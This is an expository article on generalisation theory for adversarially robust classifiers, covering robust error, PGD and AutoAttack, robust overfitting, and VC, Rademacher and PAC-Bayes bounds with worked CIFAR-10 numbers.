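# Generalisation bounds for adversarially robust learning: perturbation diversity, certificates and uniform convergence

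## Robust error, the generalisation gap and the meanings of "unseen attack"

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. Typically, a neural network labels a photograph correctly but gives it a different label after an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training, the most widely used defence, trains the network on such altered copies instead of the originals. The trained network typically withstands attack far more often on its training images than on new ones, and its resistance can fall further when the kind of alteration differs from the one used in training.

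A generalisation bound is a theorem that uses quantities computed on a finite training sample, such as the training error and the sample size, to put an upper limit on the error elsewhere. "Error" and "elsewhere" both need exact definitions, because papers use these words for different things.

### Robust error and adversarial training

Let $x$ be an input with $D$ coordinates (for an image, its pixel values) and $y$ its correct label. The perturbation set $S(x)$, also called the threat model, is the set of altered versions of $x$ that the attacker may choose from. It always contains $x$ itself. Most work uses a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$. An $\ell_\infty$ ball allows each coordinate to change by at most $\varepsilon$, while an $\ell_2$ ball limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to $\varepsilon$. A common choice for colour images is the $\ell_\infty$ ball with $\varepsilon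 = 8/255$, which is eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale.

For a classifier $f$ that labels $x$ correctly, an adversarial example is any $x'$ in $S(x)$ with $f(x') \neq y$. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, add the sensible condition that $x'$ must itself be a legal input, so that no pixel leaves the range from 0 to 1. Robust error is the share of examples for which the attacker has at least one winning choice:

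$$R_S(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\text{there is an } x' \in S(x) \text{ with } f(x') \neq y\big].$$

A hat, as in $\hat R_S(f)$, marks the same share computed on the $n$ training examples. An image counts as an error if the network mislabels a single altered copy of it, even if it labels a million others correctly. Many papers instead report robust accuracy, which is 100% minus robust error.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of training as a min-max problem:

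$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights and $L$ a loss function, normally cross-entropy, which replaces the all-or-nothing error with a quantity that has useful gradients. The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the permitted copy of the input with the highest loss, and the defender solves the outer minimisation by choosing weights that keep even that loss low. This formulation is attractive because if the loss is low enough at the worst member of $S(x)$, it is low at every member, and no permitted alteration fools the network, whatever method the attacker uses to look for one.

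The learner has only $n$ examples, so it cannot compute the average over all possible ones. Robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM) is the idealised procedure that picks, from a given class, the classifier with the lowest robust error on those examples. Adversarial training approximates RERM by running an attack on each batch of data, then adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs the attack found.

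### How attacks search the set

No formula gives the inner maximum for a neural network, so attackers search for it. The standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point of $S(x)$, computes how the loss responds to each coordinate, moves every coordinate by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and projects the result back into $S(x)$ if it has strayed outside:

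$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big).$$

For an $\ell_\infty$ ball, the projection $\Pi$ clips each coordinate to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and $\alpha = 2/255$, eight steps can move a coordinate from one face of the ball to the opposite face. Ten steps (PGD-10) is a common setting. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single large step.

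To test how well PGD searches for the worst perturbation, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to every gradient-based attack, but granted that there might be isolated maxima with higher loss that such attacks rarely find.

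Croce and Hein found that PGD can also fail because of its fixed step size or its use of cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but pushes its stated confidence towards 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy then rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, so PGD has no direction to follow and the network wrongly appears robust. In one published CIFAR-10 defence, the gradient vanished in almost every coordinate, and dividing the scores by a constant made the attack work again.

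AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks with no parameters for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adapt the step size. They begin with steps of $2\varepsilon$, halve the step when fewer than three quarters of recent moves have raised the loss, and then resume from the best point so far. One uses cross-entropy and the other uses a new loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled. The other two attacks are FAB, which is also gradient-based, and Square Attack, which only queries the network's outputs. The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Over 43 defences, average robust accuracy under the best fixed-step PGD was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with the new loss. Adaptive steps lowered the latter to 48.53%.

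Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They rightly recommend it as a minimum test. Any attack can only show that errors exist, so the error it finds is a lower limit on the true robust error. An upper limit for a given input requires a proof that covers all of $S(x)$, known as a certificate.

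### The gap as a sum of three parts

Suppose that a developer trains with attack $A$ on perturbation set $S$, and the deployed network then meets an attacker who uses a different set $T$. The developer knows $\hat R^A_S(f)$, the share of training examples on which $A$ finds an error. The quantity that matters is $R_T(f)$, the true robust error on new data under $T$. The difference splits into three:

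$$R_T(f) - \hat R^A_S(f) = \underbrace{\hat R_S(f) - \hat R^A_S(f)}_{\text{attack gap}} + \underbrace{R_S(f) - \hat R_S(f)}_{\text{sample gap}} + \underbrace{R_T(f) - R_S(f)}_{\text{threat-model gap}}$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so the identity holds for any classifier and any data. For example, suppose PGD finds errors for 10% of a network's training images, and an exhaustive search would find them for 13%. On new images, the robust error is 50% under $S$ and 75% under the wider set $T$. The error under $T$ is then 65 percentage points higher than the 10% its developer measured, with 3 points from the attack gap, 37 from the sample gap and 25 from the threat-model gap.

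The split is useful because the parts need very different remedies. A stronger attack during training would address the 3 points and leave most of the other 62 unchanged. More training images could reduce the 37 points. The 25 points would remain even with unlimited data, because the network has learned to withstand $S$ and the attacker no longer uses $S$.

The attack gap is never negative. The threat-model gap is positive or zero when $T$ contains $S$, and negative or zero when $S$ contains $T$. Its size also depends on the order of the steps. If the same network had 40% robust error under $T$ on its training images, one could instead count 27 points for the change of perturbation set (13 to 40) and 35 for the change of data (40 to 75), with the same total of 62. The order in the formula, data first and perturbation set second, is a convention. It is convenient because the sample gap then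 depends only on the perturbation set used in training.

Experiments do not measure these parts directly. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) follows the common practice of subtracting robust accuracy on the test set from robust accuracy on the training set, both under the same attack (PGD-10 by default). The result equals the sample gap plus the attack gap on training data minus the attack gap on test data. If PGD found 46 of the 50 points of test error in the example above, the measured gap would be 36 points, while the true gap would be 37. The discrepancy is small as long as the attack misses about as much error on the training set as on the test set.

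An attack can miss a considerable share of the robust error. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested adversarially trained ResNet-18s, which are mid-sized image networks, on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over three runs. On the same networks, PGD with 10 steps (PGD-10) found 48.2% robust error on the test set, PGD with 100 steps found 49.7%, and AutoAttack found 53.3%. The attack gap of PGD-10 on those test images was therefore at least 5 percentage points, and using ten times as many steps reduced it by only 1.5 points.

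### Three things called an "unseen attack"

Papers often claim robustness to "unseen" or "unforeseen" attacks. These terms have at least three meanings, and each belongs to a different part of the sum.

An attack can be unseen because the *algorithm* is new. For example, someone trains a network with PGD in an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 and then tests it with Square Attack in the same ball. The permitted perturbations are the same, and only the search method has changed. This concerns the attack gap. If a network has low true robust error under $S$, no new algorithm that searches $S$ can produce a high error, so an unexpectedly high error under the new attack means that the earlier search was weak.

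An attack may also be unseen because the *input* is new. The attacker applies the same algorithm and radius to an image that was not in the training set, so every attack on test data is unseen in this sense. The sample gap measures the resulting increase in error, and most of the theory of robust generalisation concerns this case.

In the third usage, the *perturbation set* is new. The network was trained on small pixel changes, but the attacker rotates the image, shifts its colours or adds artificial fog. Statistics alone cannot bound this threat-model gap, because a sample attacked under $S$ guarantees nothing about $T$ unless some assumption links the two.

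In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) also formally separated the sample gap from the threat-model gap. They noticed that usage varied even among papers on new perturbation sets. Some meant broader kinds of change than those used in training, such as simulated snow or JPEG compression artefacts. Others meant any attack absent from training, including attacks weaker than the training attack. Dai and colleagues defined an adversary as unforeseen when $T$ strictly contains $S$, and foreseen when $S$ contains $T$. In the foreseen case the threat-model gap cannot be positive, so a bound on the sample gap is enough.

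In many pairs of perturbation sets, neither set contains the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 coordinates. Moving every coordinate by 8/255 stays within the usual $\ell_\infty$ ball, but the Euclidean length of that change is $(8/255)\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$, far outside the usual $\ell_2$ ball of radius 128/255, or about 0.50. Moving a single coordinate by 100/255 stays inside the $\ell_2$ ball but leaves the $\ell_\infty$ ball. When a network is trained on one of these balls and attacked with perturbations from the other, the threat-model gap can have either sign. Applying the definition requires taking $T$ as the union of the two balls.

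### Robust overfitting

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed that the sample gap is large in practice and grows with longer training. Researchers were used to ordinary networks, whose test error usually keeps falling or levels off as they are trained to fit the training data almost perfectly. Rice, Wong and Kolter tested whether the same held for adversarial training. In their main experiment, they trained a large network (a Wide ResNet) on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 in the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255. They trained for 200 passes over the data, cutting the learning rate tenfold at passes 100 and 150, and after each pass measured robust error on the test set with the same kind of attack.

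Robust test error reached its lowest point, 43.2%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. It then rose to an average of 51.4% over the last five passes, even as robust training error kept falling. Error on unaltered test images meanwhile fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so a developer tracking only ordinary accuracy would have missed the rise. Rice and colleagues named this effect robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. Robust error rose from 39.0% to 45.6% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, where they continued training published models with $\varepsilon = 4/255$, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%, though with wide fluctuations. The rise was often smaller for perturbations in $\ell_2$ balls, such as 2.7 points on CIFAR-10.

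The 8.2 points on CIFAR-10 are a rise in test error between two points in training. The sample gap, by contrast, compares test data with training data at a single point, and it already exists when test error is lowest. The experiment established that the last stretch of adversarial training widens this gap by making the network worse on new data, which stopping early avoids. With a smaller network, Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images to decide when to stop and obtained 46.9% robust test error, against 46.7% at the best point in hindsight. On their own, penalties on large weights and standard data augmentation did no better than early stopping. Only adding 500,000 extra images, labelled by another classifier, clearly improved on early stopping, and only when the two were combined, which reduced the error to 40.2%.

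Rice and colleagues also distinguished robust overfitting from "catastrophic overfitting", an attack gap in which a network trained with the one-step FGSM learns to resist that weak attack, but a stronger attack finds errors throughout the training set. Robust overfitting happens under the same attack used in training, and no attack on the training data can reveal it. When they shortened the FGSM step from 10/255 to 7/255, catastrophic overfitting disappeared, but the robust test error still climbed from 53.7% to 59.8%.

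Recent papers still report that robust test accuracy falls late in training. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), 10.21% of test samples were robust at the best point in PGD-based training but not at the end, though the network still classified the unaltered samples correctly. The share was 7.32% for TRADES, a method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on an image and on its altered copy. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports severe overfitting on CIFAR-10 at larger perturbation radii and much less at 2/255. At least one change of objective appears to remove the decline. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a variant in which attacker and defender optimise different functions. Its robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not fall late in training, while that of ordinary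 PGD training did.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained models, measures the size of the gap directly, using 20-step PGD on both training and test data. The table converts some of its CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 into error rates.

| Training method | Robust error, training data (PGD-20) | Robust error, test data (PGD-20) | Measured gap | Robust error, test data (AutoAttack) |
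|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no attack | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 | 100.0% |
| CVaR (worst of several random changes) | 65.4% | 66.6% | 1.1 | 100.0% |
| PGD adversarial training | 25.5% | 50.5% | 25.0 | 53.7% |
| TRADES | 30.7% | 46.9% | 16.1 | 51.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 37.5% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 51.6% |

Plain adversarial training thus fails on about a quarter of its training images and half of the test images. The other rows show why the gap should not be read alone. Standard training has no gap because it fails on all training and test images. CVaR training is more misleading, because it has a one-point gap and appears robust on one third of test images, but AutoAttack breaks all of them. Logit pairing, which pulls the outputs for an image and its altered copy together, has both a small gap and lower test error under PGD, but its accuracy on unaltered images is 74%, compared with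 84% for PGD training.

### Three measures of complexity

The sample gap exists because training picks the classifier that does well on these particular $n$ examples, which biases its training error downwards. Uniform convergence is the classical way to bound this gap. If training error is close to true error for *every* classifier in a class at once, it is close for whichever one training picks. The number of examples this takes depends on how rich the class is, which the theory measures in three main ways.

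The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, applies to a class $\mathcal{H}$ of two-way classifiers:

$$d = \max\big\{m : \text{some } x_1,\dots,x_m \text{ receive all } 2^m \text{ labellings from classifiers in } \mathcal{H}\big\}.$$

The VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set of points that the class can fit under every labelling. Straight lines in the plane have $d = 3$, because a line can separate the corners of a triangle under every labelling, but no set of four points allows this. For neural networks $d$ grows with the number of weights, so it is a poor guide to the experiments above, where Rice and colleagues doubled the width of their network and the best robust test error fell from 43.2% to 41.8%.

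Rademacher complexity looks at the actual data. Let $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ be the examples, $\mathcal{G}$ the class of loss functions, one per classifier, and $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$ the results of fair coin flips, each $+1$ or $-1$. Then

$$\mathrm{Rad}_n(\mathcal{G}) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \big(\xi_1 g(Z_1) + \dots + \xi_n g(Z_n)\big)\Big],$$

which measures how well the class can correlate with pure noise. For robust error, each $g$ already includes the search over $S(x)$. The standard bound says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every sample gap in the class is at most $2\,\mathrm{Rad}_n(\mathcal{G}) + \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ for errors between 0 and 1. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is 0.0055, about half a percentage point.

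More, Das and colleagues (2026) rearrange this inequality in *Does Order Matter* to show that a large robust gap implies a large Rademacher complexity. If we treat the measured 25-point gap of PGD training as the sample gap, the complexity is at least $(0.250 - 0.0055)/2 \approx 0.12$. Nearly all of the observed gap must therefore come from the richness of the class, with very little due to sampling chance.

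PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" for "probably approximately correct") replace the single classifier with a probability distribution over classifiers. One fixes a distribution $P$ before seeing the data, and training produces another, $Q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $Q$ at once,

$$\mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}\, R_S(f) \le \mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}\, \hat R_S(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

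The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ measures how far training on the data moved the distribution from its starting point $P$ to $Q$. With $n = 50{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$ again, a divergence of 1 adds one percentage point to the bound and a divergence of 5,000 adds 22. The formula does not include the size of the class, so a very large network can still have a useful bound if training ends close to where $P$ puts most of its weight.

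## Uniform-convergence bounds when the perturbation set is known

When the attacker uses the same perturbation set that the developer used in training, the threat-model gap is zero, leaving the sample gap and the attack gap. The theorems below also assume that the learner finds the worst member of $S(x)$ exactly, which removes the attack gap. The robust loss of a classifier is then an ordinary function of the example $(x,y)$, so the uniform-convergence theorems of the previous section apply unchanged. Applying them requires a measure of how rich the class of robust losses is. Searching over $S(x)$ can make this class richer than the class of ordinary losses, and the bounds differ mainly in how they control this increase.

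### Finite perturbation sets

Suppose that the attacker has at most $k$ options per input, like a spammer who can choose among $k$ wordings of a message. Let the class of classifiers have VC dimension $d$, and take $m$ examples. The labels that a classifier gives to the $mk$ altered versions determine which of the $m$ examples it gets robustly right. By Sauer's lemma, a standard counting result, a class of VC dimension $d$ can label $N \ge d$ points in at most $(eN/d)^d$ different ways. The class therefore produces at most $(emk/d)^d$ patterns of robust errors on the $m$ examples. If it could produce all $2^m$ patterns, then

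$$2^m \le \Big(\frac{emk}{d}\Big)^d, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m \le d \log_2\frac{emk}{d}.$$

The right-hand side grows only logarithmically in $m$, so the inequality fails once $m$ exceeds a multiple of $d \log k$. The VC dimension of the robust errors is thus of order $d\log k$, and a sample of order

$$n = \frac{d\log k + \log(1/\delta)}{\eta^2}$$

keeps every sample gap in the class below $\eta$ with probability $1-\delta$. Extra perturbations are cheap in this regime. With a thousand per input, the inequality allows $m$ up to about $15.3d$, and with a million, up to about $26.1d$.

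The $k$ appears inside the logarithm because one classifier labels all $k$ versions of an input. In *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018) used a cruder count and obtained a sample size of order $(d\,k\log k + \log(1/\delta))/\eta^2$. Their proof treats the errors on each of the $k$ versions as a separate class and allows a different classifier for each version. The count becomes $(em/d)^{dk}$, and for a thousand perturbations the limit on $m$ rises a thousandfold, from $15.3d$ to about $15{,}300d$. Their bound still improved on earlier work by Feige, Mansour and Schapire, whose sample size grew as $1/\eta^4$ and whose analysis covered only finite classes.

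Attias and colleagues state their theorem for mixtures, in which the learner picks one of several classifiers at random for each prediction. One step of the proof replaces the maximum of an average with the average of the maxima, which is at least as large. But this step is applied inside a sum whose terms have random signs, and the inequality reverses for terms with a negative sign. The proof as written therefore supports the result for single classifiers but not for mixtures.

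For an infinite perturbation set, $mk$ is infinite and Sauer's lemma gives no finite bound. For digital images the set is finite, because an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 lets each coordinate take at most 17 brightness levels. For a CIFAR-10 image, $k$ is then at most $17^{3072}$, and $\log_2 k$ is at most about 12,557. The resulting bound is still too large to be useful, since even for $d = 1$ and a target of $\eta = 0.1$ it requires about 1.26 million images before constants, 25 times the CIFAR-10 training set. The bound on $\log_2 k$ is also proportional to the dimension $D$, so doubling the number of pixels doubles the number of images required.

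A better counting argument cannot give a bound for every class, because some classes with small $d$ have robust errors of infinite VC dimension. RERM itself can fail on these classes, as the next section explains. For other classes, the VC dimension does not increase under attack even when the perturbation set is infinite, as Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) showed for linear classifiers. The increase depends on how the perturbation set interacts with the class, and linear classifiers are simple enough to calculate it exactly.

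### Linear classifiers and the dimension factor

The VC dimension of linear classifiers ignores the size of the weights. Rademacher complexity takes it into account, and there the attack does leave a mark. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, studied classifiers that compute $\langle w, x\rangle$ and predict its sign, with labels $y = \pm 1$ and the constraint $\|w\|_p \le W$. The margin $y\langle w,x\rangle$ is positive when the prediction is correct. An attacker in the $\ell_\infty$ ball lowers it most by moving every coordinate a distance $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, so that

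$$\min_{x' \in S(x)} y\langle w, x'\rangle = y\langle w, x\rangle - \varepsilon\|w\|_1.$$

The attack subtracts the same amount from the margin of every example. In the definition of Rademacher complexity, this adds $-\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ times the average of $n$ fair coin flips, and such an average typically has size $1/\sqrt n$. Among weight vectors with $\|w\|_p \le W$, the largest possible $\|w\|_1$ is $W D^{1/q}$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. Writing $\mathcal F$ for the class of ordinary margins and $\tilde{\mathcal F}$ for the class of attacked margins, Yin and colleagues proved that

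$$\max\Big\{\mathrm{Rad}_n(\mathcal F),\; c\,\varepsilon W \frac{D^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}\Big\} \;\le\; \mathrm{Rad}_n(\tilde{\mathcal F}) \;\le\; \mathrm{Rad}_n(\mathcal F) + \varepsilon W\frac{D^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}$$

for a constant $c$ between 0 and 1. The two sides match up to a constant factor, so the dimension factor is a real property of the class and no better proof can remove it. It vanishes only at $p = 1$, where $q$ is infinite and $D^{1/q} = 1$. The table gives the added term for $D = 3072$, $n = 50{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and $W = 1$.

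| Norm that limits the weights | Dimension factor | Added term |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 1 | 0.00014 |
| $\ell_2$ (Euclidean) | 55.4 | 0.0078 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 3,072 | 0.43 |

The Euclidean case allows a direct comparison with the ordinary term, which is at most $W$ times the typical length of an input, divided by $\sqrt n$. If the pixel values of an image have a root mean square of 0.5, its length is $0.5\sqrt{3072} \approx 27.7$, and the ordinary term is at most 0.124. The attack adds 0.008 to this, or about 6%. This percentage is $\varepsilon$ divided by the typical pixel value, regardless of the image's size, because the length of an image also grows as $\sqrt D$ and the dimension cancels. The explicit $D^{1/q}$ in the theorem looks alarming mainly because the ordinary term's dependence on dimension is implicit in the length of the data.

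Yin and colleagues turn complexity into a bound on error by using a ramp loss, which equals 1 for a wrong answer and falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises to a chosen value $\gamma$. This multiplies the complexity by at most $1/\gamma$. For a two-class problem with 50,000 images of this size, $\gamma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound on ordinary error is the share of training images with margin below 1, plus 26.6 percentage points. The bound on error under attack is the share with *attacked* margin below 1, plus 28.2 points. For a linear classifier, the attack therefore adds only 1.6 points to the bound on the gap between training and test error, but it may raise the training share much more, since it can lower a margin by as much as $(8/255)\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$ when the weights have unit length.

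Yin and colleagues found that, on MNIST, a penalty on the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights reduced the gap, as the $\ell_1$ row of the table suggests it should. They trained linear classifiers on only 1,000 images at a time to make the gap easy to see. The gap also grew with the number of input dimensions. An $\ell_1$ limit helps when a few pixels are enough to classify the image, but not when the weight must be spread evenly over all of them. A weight vector of unit Euclidean length spread in this way has an $\ell_1$ norm of 55.4, so a class with an $\ell_1$ limit needs $W = 55.4$ to include it, and the added term is again 0.0078.

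The dimension can matter much more for particular data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) considered two classes, each a spherical Gaussian cloud in $D$ dimensions. A constant number of examples is enough to learn an accurate ordinary classifier, but a robust one needs on the order of $\sqrt D$ examples. This is a lower bound on the data the task requires, which an upper bound on complexity cannot provide.

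### Why deep networks were harder

The linear calculation works because the attacker's best move has a formula. A deep network has none. Yin and colleagues could still prove a lower bound. For ReLU networks, which replace negative values by zero between layers, suppose that $r$ limits the product of the layers' spectral norms. (The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.) The complexity under attack is then at least a constant times

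$$r\Big(\frac{\|X\|_F}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{D}{n}}\Big),$$

where $\|X\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel values in the training set. They contrast the $\sqrt D$ with ordinary upper bounds, in which the dimension appears only through a logarithm. Here too the contrast is weaker than it looks. For images with the typical pixel value of 0.5, the first term is also proportional to $\sqrt{D/n}$, and the second is again 6% of it. A lower bound on complexity also concerns the worst network in the class, while training may pick one whose gap is far smaller.

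One upper bound on the robust error of a network with one hidden layer replaces the robust loss with a larger, computable quantity obtained by semidefinite relaxation. The bound has no explicit polynomial dependence on dimension if the first layer has a bounded $\ell_1$ norm. It is valid for true robust error, but its training term is the relaxed loss rather than the robust training error. When the relaxation is loose, this term is large and the bound gives little information about the gap between robust training error and robust test error.

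Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, used covering numbers to bound the robust loss itself for networks of any depth. A $\zeta$-cover is a finite list of functions such that every function in the class is within $\zeta$ of one on the list, as measured on the training examples. The covering number is the length of the shortest such list, and a standard formula (Dudley's integral) converts it into a bound on Rademacher complexity.

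For ordinary losses, mathematicians build the list one layer at a time. They cover the first layer, then treat its outputs as fixed inputs to the second, which works because the training images don't change. This procedure fails under attack because the worst perturbation of an image depends on all the layers, so adjusting the last layer changes the input to the first. Two nearly identical networks may also have quite different adversarial examples, so comparing their robust losses means comparing the networks at different inputs.

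The solution is short enough to give in full. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the losses of two networks on an example, with worst inputs $x_1^*$ and $x_2^*$ in $S(x)$, and suppose the first network has the higher robust loss. Since $x_2^*$ is the worst input for the second network, its loss at $x_1^*$ is no higher, so $h_2(x_1^*) \le h_2(x_2^*)$. Therefore

$$0 \le h_1(x_1^*) - h_2(x_2^*) \le h_1(x_1^*) - h_2(x_1^*).$$

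The difference between the two robust losses is at most the difference between the two ordinary losses at one shared input, which Xiao and colleagues call an intermediate adversarial example. The argument assumes only that a worst input exists, so it does not require a formula for the attack. Because the shared input lies in the $\varepsilon$-ball around $x$, its norm is at most $B + \varepsilon$, where $B$ is the largest norm of a training input.

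A one-dimensional example shows the effect for functions $wx$ with $|w| \le M$ and a single input with $|x| = B$. A grid of about $MB/\zeta$ values of $w$ covers the ordinary functions, and a grid of about $M(B+\varepsilon)/\zeta$ values covers the attacked ones. For $M = B = 1$, $\zeta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the two grids have about 100 and 103 values.

For deep networks, the shared input still changes with each pair of networks, so Xiao and colleagues cover the weight matrices themselves, which do not depend on any input. For a network with $l$ layers of width at most $h$, whose $j$-th weight matrix has Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) at most $M_j$, they obtain

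$$\mathrm{Rad}_n \le O\!\left(\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\,h\sqrt{l\log l}\,\prod_{j=1}^{l} M_j}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

for Euclidean attacks. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, $B$ becomes the largest pixel value and the bound gains a factor of $\sqrt D$. They also prove that for some activation function and dataset the complexity is at least of order $(B+\varepsilon)\prod_j M_j/\sqrt n$. The product of norms is therefore unavoidable for a class defined in this way, while the factor $h\sqrt{l\log l}$ might come from the proof. For two layers, the result improves on an earlier bound by Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) by a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$.

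*On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Mustafa, Lei and Kloft, 2022) computed covering numbers for adversarial losses by a different method. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023) reports that the bounds from both covering-number methods remain well above the best bounds for ordinary, non-adversarial learning. This left open whether robust learning is intrinsically more complex or whether the proofs gave looser bounds than necessary.

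### The PAC-Bayes bound

Xiao and colleagues used PAC-Bayes to answer this question for one family of bounds. They take $Q$, the distribution that training produces, to be the trained weights $w$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. They take $P$, the distribution fixed in advance, to be the same noise around zero. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is then at most $\|w\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$, which shrinks as $\sigma$ grows.

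The noise must not alter the network's decisions, however, because the goal is a statement about the trained network without noise. The proof requires that, with probability at least one half, the noise changes every margin (now the score of one class minus that of another) by less than $\gamma/2$. For an ordinary margin at an input of norm $B$, noise matrices $U_i$ added to the weight matrices $W_i$ change it by at most

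$$2eB\,\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{l}\|W_i\|_2\Big)\sum_{i=1}^{l}\frac{\|U_i\|_2}{\|W_i\|_2},$$

provided that each $U_i$ is small relative to $W_i$. Here $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the spectral norm and $e \approx 2.718$. The robust margin is the smallest margin over $S(x)$. By the same comparison at a shared input, noise changes it by at most the same expression with $B + \varepsilon$ in place of $B$. Choosing the largest $\sigma$ that meets the requirement, and inserting it into the divergence, gives with probability at least $1-\delta$

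$$R_S(f) \le \hat R_{S,\gamma}(f) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2\, l^2 h\ln(lh)\,\Phi(f) + \ln(ln/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}\right),$$

$$\Phi(f) = \prod_{i=1}^{l}\|W_i\|_2^2\;\sum_{i=1}^{l}\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2}.$$

The training term $\hat R_{S,\gamma}(f)$ is the share of training examples whose robust margin is at most $\gamma$. The attack changes the formula only by replacing $B$ with $B+\varepsilon$, so at $\varepsilon = 0$ it reduces to the bound that Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro proved for ordinary error in 2017.

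An earlier version by Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) required the norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input to stay above some $\kappa > 0$, and contained a term proportional to $\varepsilon/\kappa$. Without that assumption, the term is infinite. The earlier version also covered only particular attack algorithms, such as a one-step gradient attack. Farnia and colleagues tried to bound how far the network's whole output vector moves when both the weights and the attack change, which may be impossible without further assumptions. Xiao and colleagues needed to bound only the change in the smallest margin, a single number for which the shared-input argument works.

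In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) dropped a different simplification, the assumption that the noise on different weights is independent. Their bound includes the correlations between weights, which they turned into a penalty for adversarial training. They report that the penalty improved robustness across several architectures and datasets. These results support the penalty but do not test whether the bound is close to the true gap.

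Xiao and colleagues also extended the theorem to perturbation sets that are not balls, such as sets of rotations or colour shifts. The only change is that the largest norm of any allowed input replaces $B+\varepsilon$. A weakness of this bound is that its complexity term may not reflect the attacker's strength. An image of CIFAR-10's size with pixel values between 0 and 1 has a Euclidean norm of at most $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$, which a completely white image reaches. If $B$ has this value, the complexity term is the same for a tiny ball, for all rotations, and for an attacker who may substitute any image. Only the training term then distinguishes these attackers. The robust training error would be high for the last one, because a network cannot keep a positive margin on images that the attacker may replace freely.

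### Are the bounds informative for real networks?

Xiao and colleagues evaluated the PAC-Bayes bounds on VGG-19, a convolutional network with 19 weight layers, and compared them with the measured gaps. In the rows below, "ordinary" means ordinary training and "robust" means adversarial training.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gap, measured | 1.13% | 9.21% | 23.61% |
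| Ordinary bound | $1.33\times10^{4}$ | $1.34\times10^{9}$ | $3.41\times10^{11}$ |
| Robust gap, measured | 9.67% | 51.41% | 78.82% |
| Robust bound | $3.23\times10^{4}$ | $5.97\times10^{10}$ | $1.66\times10^{13}$ |

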